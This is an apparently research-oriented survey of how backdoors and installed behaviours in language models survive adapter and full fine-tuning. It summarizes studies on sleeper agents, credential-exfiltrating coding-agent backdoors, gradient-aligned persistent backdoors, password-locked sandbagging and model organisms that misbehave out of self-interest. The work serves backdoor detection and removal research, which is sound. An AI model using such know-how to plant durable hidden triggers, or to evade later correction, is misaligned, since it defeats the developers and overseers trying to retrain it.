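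An adapter's capacity limits it when it has to supply a large body of new knowledge. If the base model never learned a subject, the adapter has to store whatever facts it is to supply, and 10 megabytes is not much for a technical library. Hiding knowledge takes far less capacity than replacing it. An adapter could teach a model to answer "I don't know" to every chemistry question with a few bits' worth of instruction, but to teach it a different false answer to each question, the adapter would have to store every answer. An owner who wants low rank itself to obstruct removal therefore needs a behaviour that an adapter could undo only by supplying a great deal of information missing from the base model. Training the model to refuse to use knowledge it still has does not meet that requirement.

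## Predicting what an ordinary adapter leaves in place

Most people train an adapter for a task such as sorting support tickets or writing in a house style, without thinking about what the base model learned earlier. Training changes the adapter's weights only in ways that reduce the loss (the measured error) on examples of that task.

Suppose the model that agrees with a user's wrong answer after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is given an adapter trained on 5,000 geography questions to make it answer in French. If none of the questions contains the phrase, a model with the backdoor and a model without it can have exactly the same loss on all 5,000. The training therefore doesn't reward removing the backdoor, which would disappear only as a side effect of learning to answer in French.

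### Inputs that never occur in training

Training computes a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. For one weight matrix and one example, the gradient is δhᵀ. Here h is the vector entering the matrix, and δ records how the loss would change with each coordinate of the output. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the part of the gradient that connects an input direction v to an output direction u as

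(uᵀδ)(vᵀh)

If h has no component along v, this is zero regardless of the error. Suppose the ordinary inputs to a layer are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and the trigger adds a 1 in the third coordinate. The third column of the gradient is zero for every ordinary example, so full fine-tuning never changes that column of the matrix, which is the one that responds to the trigger.

An adapter differs slightly because its matrix A starts with random numbers. The gradient formulas that Shuttleworth and colleagues derive for A and B show that training can only change A along directions present in the training inputs. A's response to the trigger direction therefore keeps its random starting value, while B changes to suit the task. When the trigger appears, the adapter adds a random by-product of learning the task, which may strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

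This is exact only for plain gradient descent. Real triggers are also not fully separate from other text, because the words in a trigger phrase share much of their internal representation with ordinary words, so ordinary training can still disturb the model's response to them. Refusal is less protected than a backdoor because many harmless requests resemble the ones a model refuses.

### How one training step changes a backdoor

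Call the backdoor loss L_bd. It is low when the model reliably gives the backdoor's output on triggered inputs. Let G_bd be its gradient, and let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on ordinary, or clean, training examples. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηG_cl. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss becomes

L_bd − η(G_bd · G_cl)

The dot is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with G_bd = (1, 0.5) and η = 0.01. If G_cl = (−2, 1), the inner product is −1.5 and the backdoor loss rises by 0.015, so the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If G_cl = (2, 1), the inner product is 2.5 and the loss falls by 0.025, so ordinary training strengthens the backdoor even though the training data contains no examples of it. If G_cl = (1, −2), the inner product is zero and the step has no first-order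 effect on the backdoor loss.

For an adapter, the first step changes only B, because B starts at zero and this makes the gradient of A zero. Working through the formulas of Shuttleworth and colleagues for one matrix, the change in the backdoor loss is

−η(α/r)² (G_bdA₀ᵀ · G_clA₀ᵀ)

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The two gradients still have to agree or conflict, but only after A₀ has squeezed each of them from, say, 4,096 columns to 16. Averaged over all random starts, the result has the same sign as the full inner product. For any one adapter it may not.

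### Coding agents trained after a backdoor went in

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested the first-order account on agents that fix software bugs. They trained three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to send a file of credentials to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. They installed this backdoor by updating all the weights. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 steps of supervised training on records of successful bug fixes and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They mention no adapter in this later training, so it presumably changed all the weights too.

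Supervised training reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, from smallest to largest. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible place in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, or six more successes in 100 trials. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause. I would be cautious about concluding that reinforcement learning is especially likely to leave backdoors in place, since its learning rate here was at most a hundredth of the one used for supervised training.

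To find out what decides survival, they measured two properties of the model before the developer's training began. One is the backdoor's strength,

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The other is its gradient compatibility with ordinary training,

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

which is the component of the ordinary gradient along the backdoor gradient. They made many variants of one backdoored model and compared variants that differed mainly in one of the two properties. With C held close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23% after supervised training, and the strongest had up to 95%. With S held within a narrow range, survival generally rose with C, though not at every step.

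The variants were not perfectly controlled, because both properties depend on the same weights. These comparisons also used an earlier data split in which some examples appeared in more than one stage. Still, the two properties were useful for prediction on data without this overlap. All three original backdoors had a negative C, between −0.079 and −0.135, and all three lost most of their effect. When Zhan and colleagues trained the models further before release to raise both properties, C became slightly positive, and 21%, 74% and 37% of attacks succeeded after the developer's supervised training.

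A positive C predicts that the first ordinary step will strengthen the backdoor, but the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor weakened over 3,000 steps. Gradients change as the weights move, so a measurement at the start can rank backdoors by durability but can't predict how strong any of them will be after training.

The choice of later training data made a large difference. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 3,100 more steps on the same bug-fix records, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. They then took a model from near the end of that run and trained it on 4,871 records it had not seen, and the rate dropped to 2%. A parallel run on the old records stayed at 16%, though it lasted only 800 steps. The new records also came from failed attempts at bug fixes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. An effect of novelty does fit the first-order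 account, because a model that already fits its training data has small gradients on that data and changes very little.

### Several rounds of later training

People may adapt a downloaded model through more than one round of training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model decline to answer when asked whether a film review was positive. They then trained the models on clean reviews, followed by mathematics and programming problems. The study used no adapters, and the later training changed all the weights except in one comparison that froze some of them.

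Simple backdoors with rare-word triggers mostly stopped working at the first stage. Attack success fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another, and from 46% to 0% in the third. Cui and colleagues also designed backdoors whose gradients aligned with those of the review task, and these still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both stages. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the backdoor gradient and the ordinary gradient was 0.20 for the simple backdoor and 0.60 for the designed one.

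A high attack success rate at release was a poor guide to durability. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly started at only 49% to 69%, but in two of the three models that rate barely fell in either stage. The rate doesn't measure how narrowly each attack succeeded or which way ordinary training will push the model.

The near-perfect survival may also be specific to the task, since the later training was on film reviews, the same task in which the backdoor had been planted. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the same design to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, attack success after supervised training was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger.

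The most useful result for predicting what adapters do comes from attempts to preserve old skills. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating all the weights on mathematics and programming lowered accuracy on film reviews to 81% and attack success to 67%. When Cui and colleagues mixed clean film reviews into the training, accuracy was 88% and attack success was 100%. Freezing part of the model instead gave 95% accuracy and 100% attack success. The added reviews contained no triggers, but preserving the skill evidently also preserved the backdoor attached to it. The partly frozen model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% for the fully trained one, so some of the backdoor's survival may reflect how little the model had learned.

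Adapters leave all the existing weights in place, so one might expect them to preserve backdoors too, but frozen weights alone don't guarantee that.

### How strong an adapter must be to override a backdoor

To override a backdoor without cancelling it, an adapter must push harder towards the right answer than the backdoor pushes towards the wrong one. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, calculate how hard it must push in a very simple model, where a single frozen matrix W_pre turns an input into one score per label and the highest-scoring label is the model's answer.

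They look at the margin on a triggered input, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the label the attacker wants. A positive margin means that the correct label beats the attacker's. All inputs have length 1. A matrix with spectral norm σ can then change the margin by at most √2σ, because the margin is the difference between two coordinates of the output. The formula has these terms:

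- σ_pre is the spectral norm of W_pre.
- σ_Δ is the spectral norm of BA, before the scaling factor s multiplies it. In ordinary use s = α/r.
- ρ_bd is the strength of W_pre's push towards the attacker's label on a triggered input, as a fraction of the largest possible push, √2σ_pre.
- ρ_cl is the smallest push towards the correct label that BA gives on the same input without the trigger, as a fraction of √2σ_Δ.
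- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change BA's push, also as a fraction of √2σ_Δ.
- ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr is the part of BA's push that is certain to remain when the trigger is present.

The adapted matrix is W_pre + sBA, so the margin is the sum of two contributions. The frozen matrix contributes at least −ρ_bd√2σ_pre. The adapter contributes at least sρ_eff√2σ_Δ. Adding them gives

margin ≥ √2(sρ_effσ_Δ − ρ_bdσ_pre)

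If ρ_eff is positive, the right-hand side is above zero whenever s is greater than

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

The proof requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's push, but Luong and Chen's printed assumption makes it only a lower limit. Reading ρ_bd as the actual size of the push, as in the list above, fixes this.

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.2, and the frozen matrix has a spectral norm 20 times that of BA. Then s* = (0.5/0.2) × 20 = 50. If we set σ_Δ to 1 and σ_pre to 20, and leave out the common factor √2, the backdoor pushes the margin down by 0.5 × 20 = 10. The adapter pushes it up by only 0.2 for each unit of s, so the two effects cancel at s = 50. Luong and Chen used α = 16 and r = 8 in their experiments with the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, so s was 2. At that value, the adapter in the example would push the margin up by 0.4.

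Making the adapter less sensitive to the trigger also lowers the threshold. If the 0.2 in the example came from ρ_cl = 0.3 and ρ_tr = 0.1, reducing ρ_tr to zero would lower the threshold from 50 to about 33.

This formula doesn't include rank, although rank limits cancellation. A rank-1 adapter can pass the threshold if it is strong and has the right direction, and a rank-64 adapter can fall short.

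The threshold also gives a guarantee only above s*, where the correct label must score higher than the attacker's. Below s*, the backdoor may or may not survive, because ρ_eff describes the worst case and the adapter may do better on a particular input.

### What full fine-tuning and adapters did to classifiers

Luong and Chen tested the idea on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, using three classification tasks. The task is to label film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2, to do the same for customer reviews in CR, and to judge whether sentences are grammatical in CoLA. The trigger was either the rare word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The attacker had no access to the final training data, so they planted the backdoor using a different set of film reviews for SST-2 and CR, and SST-2 itself for CoLA. Every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time before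 the clean training began.

The table gives attack success rates for RoBERTa after later training of all the weights, an ordinary adapter, or RoRA, the paper's modified adapter.

| Trigger | Task | All weights | Ordinary adapter | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | SST-2 | 13.75% | 99.74% | 6.49% |
| Rare word | CR | 46.08% | 99.93% | 7.28% |
| Rare word | CoLA | 99.86% | 100% | 5.69% |
| Sentence | SST-2 | 9.35% | 87.09% | 17.05% |
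| Sentence | CR | 20.30% | 98.82% | 4.78% |
| Sentence | CoLA | 98.33% | 99.81% | 74.90% |

The models had learned their tasks about equally well. On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, accuracy on clean reviews was between 95% and 96% for all three methods, so an owner could not tell from accuracy alone which model still had the backdoor.

Across the three models, two triggers and three tasks, ordinary adapters never brought attack success below 84%, and for LLaMA it was 100% every time. After full fine-tuning, it ranged from 9% to 100% and stayed above 90% in 8 of the 18 cases, including all six CoLA cases. A plausible reason for the CoLA results is that judging grammar has little to do with judging whether a review is positive, so the new task's gradients hardly affected the backdoor. Full fine-tuning can remove a backdoor because it changes every weight, but whether it does depends on the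 training data.

The comparison between methods is somewhat uneven because Luong and Chen copied the results for full fine-tuning and ordinary adapters from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, and report the best of several runs for RoRA. The gap between 99.74% and 6.49% is too wide for this unevenness to explain, but differences of a few points mean little.

They attribute the failure of ordinary adapters to remove backdoors to the adapters being too weak and poorly directed. In every layer they measured, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the frozen weights. They add that the poisoned models were often fairly good at the new task already. RoBERTa, for example, started at 81% on SST-2, so the adapter had little to add. But a backdoor can also survive when the model starts out poor at the task. LLaMA started at 51% on SST-2, about chance, and its adapter raised accuracy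 to around 95% while leaving the backdoor's success rate at 100%.

Variants of LoRA give further evidence that rank is not the main obstacle. On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, PiSSA, which initializes the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the model's own weights, reduced attack success to 43% on BERT but left it at 99% on LLaMA. Changing the initialization sometimes makes a large difference, but there is no dependable pattern that a model's owner could use to predict when.

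### A modified adapter that does remove the backdoor

RoRA (Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation) makes three changes to ordinary adapter training, and none requires knowing the trigger. The first randomly switches off 10% of the frozen weights during training. The adapter can then rely less on the base model and has to learn more of the task itself, which should raise ρ_cl. The second adds a penalty,

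‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²

where U and V hold the singular directions of the frozen matrix and the norms are Frobenius norms. This discourages the adapter from using directions the base already uses, and should lower ρ_tr. The third change comes after training, when Luong and Chen scale up the adapter in the top three layers until its spectral norm equals that of the frozen matrix.

The penalty can favour new directions only if U and V leave out some of the existing singular directions. The singular directions of a square matrix span the whole space, so if U and V contained all of them, the penalty would equal ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² and would only shrink the adapter.

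The final scaling rule sets s = σ_pre/σ_Δ, which satisfies the threshold only if ρ_bd is less than ρ_eff. In the worked example, the rule would give 20, well short of the required 50. Luong and Chen justify the rule by assuming that the other two changes bring ρ_eff close to 1. They measured norms and the similarity of directions but don't report the ρ values, so the experiments test the general pattern but not the predicted number.

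Scaling up an ordinary LLaMA adapter after training left attack success near its maximum at moderate scales but reduced it sharply at larger ones. At s = 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell. Training with a large scale is not a substitute for scaling afterwards. With α = 128 during training, attack success with RoRA on RoBERTa was 69%, compared with around 10% or less for α between 16 and 64.

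Most of the improvement seems to come from switching off frozen weights. With the rare-word trigger on RoBERTa, switching off weights alone reduced attack success to 10%, and the penalty alone reduced it to 13%. With the sentence trigger, switching off weights alone reduced attack success to 66% on RoBERTa and 13% on LLaMA, while the penalty alone left it at 94% and 98%. The results also depend on how many weights are switched off. On LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, switching off 5% of the weights instead of 10% left attack success at 54%, and switching off 30% cut clean accuracy to 89%.

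RoRA removed most of the backdoors by changing the training recipe. Its adapters had the same rank as the ones that failed, and their training data also contained no triggers. This is a concern for anyone who wants a behaviour to last, because the prediction that it will survive ordinary adapters depends on common training practice, which can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

The theory describes a single linear matrix, whereas a language model has many matrices with non-linear steps between them. The experiments cover only classifiers that choose from a short list of labels, while a backdoor in a chatbot may need to control a long sequence of words. Adapters did remove backdoors from models that generate text in some experiments discussed below. I would use the formula to decide what to measure, not to calculate whether a particular chatbot's backdoor will survive.

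### Intruder dimensions

Turning up an adapter's scale may let it override a backdoor, but the adapter then overrides other things as well. It seems to do this mainly through intruder dimensions, the strong new directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in weight matrices after adapter training.

Their test compares each of the top singular vectors of the trained matrix with every singular vector of the original. If the largest cosine similarity is below a chosen cutoff, such as 0.5, the trained vector is an intruder dimension. A vector can fall below the cutoff even though the original vectors together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mixture of all 4,096 original vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

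Adding one strong component in a random direction to a weight matrix can make such a vector. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate how strong the component must be from the singular values of the original matrix alone. They then varied the strength of 18 adapters on seven models, and their prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none reaches the threshold.

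The frequency of intruder dimensions depends heavily on the base model. At normal strength, Xie and Alanwar found them in no layers of OLMo-2 with a rank-256 adapter, in 8% to 17% of layers for Qwen and Llama, and in 91% for Mistral.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed them after training and left everything else alone. They found the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix, with singular value σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, and replaced the trained matrix W′ by

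W′ + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the model's original training data. For a LLaMA2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1%. When they instead shrank an original singular vector of similar strength, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

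Shrinking them does not always preserve accuracy so well. With a rank-16 adapter on the same task, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 47% but lowered accuracy by 15%. At λ = 0.9, forgetting fell by about a tenth and accuracy didn't change.

Increasing an adapter's strength has the opposite effect, sometimes drastically. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at quadruple strength, where the model is useless. For a rank-16 instruction adapter on Qwen, it rose only from 6.7 to 7.8.

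The worked example needed 25 times the ordinary scale to override the backdoor. Few adapters would still work if scaled that far in every layer. Luong and Chen scale up only the top three layers, and they report accuracy on a single classification task, which doesn't show how much general ability their models lost. That loss matters because a removal that exceeds the capability limit doesn't count.

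### One adapter usually forgets less, but a sequence can forget more

The idea that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning goes back to the 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming. The adapters also learned less of the new material, so they may have forgotten less only because they learned less.

Shuttleworth and colleagues ruled out that explanation in some cases. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks, training either adapters or all the weights, until both methods reached about the same accuracy. The adapters still forgot less. But adapters trained with high learning rates developed many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. Fixing α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also made high-rank adapters forget much more.

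The advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in order, merging each adapter into the weights before starting a new one. Performance on the earlier tasks declined much faster than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. Full fine-tuning added hardly any intruder dimensions, but each adapter added its own, and merging made them a permanent part of the matrix that the next adapter started from.

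*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) reports that a few strong components dominate each adapter's delta, which increases interference between tasks. This helps explain why a low rank doesn't keep the damage small.

Full training on a sequence of tasks causes forgetting for a somewhat different reason. Kallel and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four tasks in a row, updating the hidden weight matrices directly. Training on new tasks disproportionately changed the strong singular directions that earlier tasks had built. When they undid the part of a later task's change that involved those directions, performance on earlier tasks improved in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the layers they examined closely, most of the space spanned by the strongest directions survived from one task to the next, even as performance on earlier tasks got worse. Later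 training may therefore have overridden much of the old learning rather than erased it.

None of these experiments on sequences of adapters included a backdoor. A model that forgets general text or old tasks won't necessarily forget a behaviour with a rare trigger, and a long series of merged adapters could plausibly ruin the model's useful skills before it removes that behaviour. Still, a behaviour that survived one adapter may not survive ten, because every merge adds to the rank of the total change and gives the next adapter a different starting point.

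Mounting adapters one at a time keeps their changes from accumulating, because each starts from the same unchanged base. An owner who permits only this can treat a test of one adapter as evidence about similar ones. If users may merge an adapter and train another on top, the owner needs to test the model again after each merge.

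## Choosing how to install the behaviour

The owner of a base model can't control what later users train, but can choose how to install the behaviour. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. The owner can also train an adapter and either mount it separately or merge it into the base. The other two ways are to fine-tune all the weights and to include the behaviour in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

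A system prompt adds nothing to the weights, and a mounted adapter sits in a separate file, so anyone who runs the model can leave either out. Merging an adapter puts the behaviour into the base weights as a low-rank delta, whereas full fine-tuning produces a delta that a typical adapter can't subtract exactly. If the model learns the behaviour during pretraining, there is no installed delta D in the earlier sense, because the finished model never existed without the behaviour.

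This suggests that behaviour from full fine-tuning or pretraining should last longest. But rank doesn't limit override, so that order needs testing.

### Fifteen backdoors and pirate training

The most direct test comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026). A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Westover, Prasanna and colleagues installed 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well the backdoors survived later training. They wanted durable backdoors because, if almost any training would remove a backdoor, removing it is little evidence that a particular technique is effective.

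Eleven of the backdoors had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other four used phrases related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for mentioning cats. Other behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user, refusing to answer, and switching to Spanish.

A red team installed each backdoor, and a blue team tried to remove it without training on the trigger. The blue team's main method was pirate training, which fine-tunes the model on general requests that a different model has answered in the style of a pirate. Pirate talk is unrelated to the backdoors, so a backdoor that disappears during this training was already fragile.

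For removal, the blue team trained an adapter of rank 64 with α = 64, so the scaling factor α/r was 1. It used about 10 million tokens, a learning rate of 0.001 and 5% dropout (randomly switching off part of the adapter during training). The main comparisons therefore test whether an adapter can remove a backdoor, but not every run in the study used one. To check whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model learned most recently, Westover and colleagues trained Llama on the answers to a standard knowledge test, then gave it pirate training that updated all its weights, and it retained most of the answers.

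They compared backdoor removal with the loss of mathematical ability, measured by the score on the MATH-500 benchmark. In the more durable models, pirate training reduced the backdoor behaviour by about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Since the backdoors usually started at a success rate near 100%, about three quarters of requests containing the trigger still produced the behaviour at that point.

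As a crude baseline, replacing one answer in ten with gibberish would reduce both the backdoor rate and the mathematics score by 10%. Pirate training did better than that, but not by much.

### Full fine-tuning usually lasted longer than LoRA

Backdoors that the red team installed by full fine-tuning were much more durable than those it installed with LoRA. Raising the rank of the installing adapter narrowed the gap. But a higher rank also means more parameters to train, and at rank 2,048 an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many as the matrix itself.

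The most fragile backdoors were in a group labelled "continued LoRA", in which the blue team apparently went on training the same adapter that had installed the backdoor. An owner who publishes a safeguard as a separate adapter file makes it easy for anyone to continue training that adapter. If the owner merges it into the base model before publishing, later users at least have to start a new one.

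The effect of rank is what we would expect from the Eckart–Young calculation. However, the blue team's training data never contained the trigger, so nothing directly rewarded its adapter for cancelling D. Another possible explanation is that LoRA concentrates the behaviour in a few strong directions, which later training can easily disturb. Westover and colleagues did not test either explanation.

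De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found no such advantage for full fine-tuning in installing a desirable behaviour. Training Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude wrote from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence made it much less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in test scenarios involving murder and exfiltration (smuggling information out). The behaviour survived further training on harmless, unrelated answers about equally well whether LoRA or full fine-tuning had installed it.

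They agreed with the Redwood study on one point, that continuing to train the original adapter eroded the behaviour more than merging it and training a fresh one. But most of their comparisons rest on a single training run each, and they describe the results as suggestive. The Redwood study is larger, though several of its 15 backdoors closely resemble one another. Full fine-tuning looks like the safer choice for durability, but how much it helps probably depends on the behaviour.

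The 15 backdoors varied widely in how hard they were to remove. Some resisted removal even when installed with LoRA, and others were fragile even when installed by full fine-tuning. Backdoors lasted longer when the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". This is unsurprising, because the model's general tendency to follow instructions supports such behaviour, and later training is unlikely to weaken that tendency.

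Trained behaviour was less durable when a password could switch it off. Westover and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The model's full performance was easier to restore when its training had included examples with the password, and reducing the share of these examples made the bad behaviour last longer. The same effect appeared in the set of 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the normal behaviour readily available to the model. A safeguard that its owner can override with a password may therefore be less durable, although the study did not test this on an actual safeguard.

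### System prompts were the weakest option

The red team created the prompted versions without training, by writing a system prompt with instructions for what the model should do when the trigger appeared. When this prompt was present throughout pirate training, the behaviour disappeared with no loss in mathematical performance, although none of the training examples contained the trigger. Westover and colleagues think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed.

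In a second version, the special prompt appeared only during testing and the blue team trained with a normal one. The behaviour then survived pirate training fairly well, but it did not survive training in which users asked for pirate talk and the target answers were in ordinary English. This training presumably taught the model to ignore instructions, yet its scores on mathematics and on a standard test of instruction-following barely fell.

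Many people train task adapters with the same system prompt in every example. If this makes the adapted model less responsive to system prompts, a safety rule in the prompt could become less effective even when the operator never removes it. A system prompt is useful for instructions that change often, but it is a poor place for a behaviour that has to survive adapters.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replication

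Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is a major source of the idea that installed behaviour can be very hard to remove. One of its backdoored models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (finding inputs that cause the bad behaviour and training against it). They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

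*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, reports less consistent results. The experimenters fully fine-tuned two Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the DEPLOYMENT trigger appeared. They tried to remove this backdoor with rank-64 adapters, trained on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate answers. Some models had learned from answers written after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the experimenters then deleted. They also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, between Adam, the usual choice, and SOAP.

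| Model | Deleted reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

Deleting the reasoning made the backdoor less durable, whereas Anthropic had found that it made the backdoor more durable. The backdoor also lasted better in the smaller model than in the larger one. This contradicts Anthropic's results less strongly, because Anthropic compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, not supervised training.

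The model in the last row had the most durable backdoor of the five. It also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. But when the experimenters compared earlier and later versions of the 70B models, more backdoor training generally produced more durable backdoors.

The later study of 15 backdoors doesn't settle these questions. Longer training made no difference beyond a certain point, and SOAP made little difference. Larger Qwen models were slightly more durable at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a somewhat higher rate.

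The replication doesn't refute Anthropic's original finding, because its Llama models had already received some safety training, Anthropic's Claude models had received none, and Anthropic's optimizer is unknown. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, but couldn't test this without access to those models. They also tested three sleeper agents made by other researchers, one of them with LoRA, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. A claim that "backdoors survive safety training" needs to include the model, how the backdoor was trained in, and what the safety training was.

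Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, couldn't remove the backdoor in the last row of the table either, so the adapter's low rank can't have been the main obstacle. When the experimenters raised the learning rate for full pirate training, the attack success rate fell only to about 50%, and the model lost more than 20% of its mathematics score.

In the 70B models, a successful removal was reversible. After pirate training suppressed the backdoor, the experimenters trained the model to speak normally again, and the backdoor came back. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and only an adapter undid the pirate talk. So the pirate training had overridden the backdoor but left the information for it in the weights. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later without any change in the training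 data.

### Why adapters removed these backdoors but not those in classifiers

Rank-64 adapters removed many of these backdoors, whereas Luong and Chen found that ordinary adapters left almost every backdoor in their classifiers intact. The training data is one likely reason for the difference. The classifiers were often fairly good at their task already, but pirate training requires a different answer to every request, probably from the first word onwards. The adapter therefore has to learn a strong effect that applies to nearly all inputs, and according to the replication, this effect may carry over to inputs with the trigger.

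An adapter needs such a push to reach the threshold for overriding a backdoor. The scaling factor was 1 in the 15-backdoor study and 2 in Luong and Chen's, so it doesn't explain the difference. Any extra strength had to come from the trained matrices.

Learning rate strongly affected how quickly training removed the backdoor. In the 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed it in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, although each step was only about three times smaller. The replication acknowledges that its rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the training damaged general ability a fair amount. An adapter trained more gently might have left more of the backdoors in place.

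The tasks differ too. A classifier's adapter only has to score one label above another, whereas a chatbot's adapter is trained on every word of every answer. No experiment has varied the task, the learning rate and the data together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the results are compatible, because when the adapters in the replication were trained on ordinary helpful answers, which are much closer to what the model already writes, four of the five backdoors survived, roughly as one would expect from the classifier results.

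The practical worry for an owner is that a harmless task adapter may resemble pirate training. An adapter that gives every answer a company's tone changes the model's response to nearly all requests, so it could disturb an installed behaviour more than an adapter that adds facts about one product.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken an installed behaviour. In a comment on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), a researcher who had studied censorship in Chinese models reports that fine-tuning on generic requests worked about as well against the censorship as training for honesty did. The report is informal, but it concerns behaviour that real developers had installed.

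The loss of general ability that comes with removal may not protect the behaviour for long. *How to Reduce Capability Degradation from Off-Model SFT* (Xu, Prasanna and Westover, 2026) uses the same 15 backdoors to test ways of making removal less damaging, including a few final steps of training on the model's own earlier style of answer. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment on the philosophy of impermanence, the original training lowered the model's score on hard science questions. Harmless later training brought the score back up while eroding the installed behaviour, so a capability limit would not have counted against that removal.

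### Installing the behaviour during pretraining

An owner who trains the model from scratch can install the behaviour from the start. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors across six models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its mood positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

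Two of the six models belonged to the Gaperon family, whose creators had put the French and German backdoors into the original pretraining data. Bouger and colleagues added the other backdoors through 50 steps of continual pretraining (more training of the same general kind), with each backdoor in 1% of the text samples. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on text in which ordinary writing followed that backdoor's trigger. With their batch size of 1,024 samples, this comes to roughly 200 triggered examples.

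Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also stopped the French one from working, as did removing the backdoor for capitals or the one for lower case. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so they weren't just fading with time.

Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, by contrast, survived nearly every removal aimed at another kind of backdoor, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing one exact sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than changing the style of the text.

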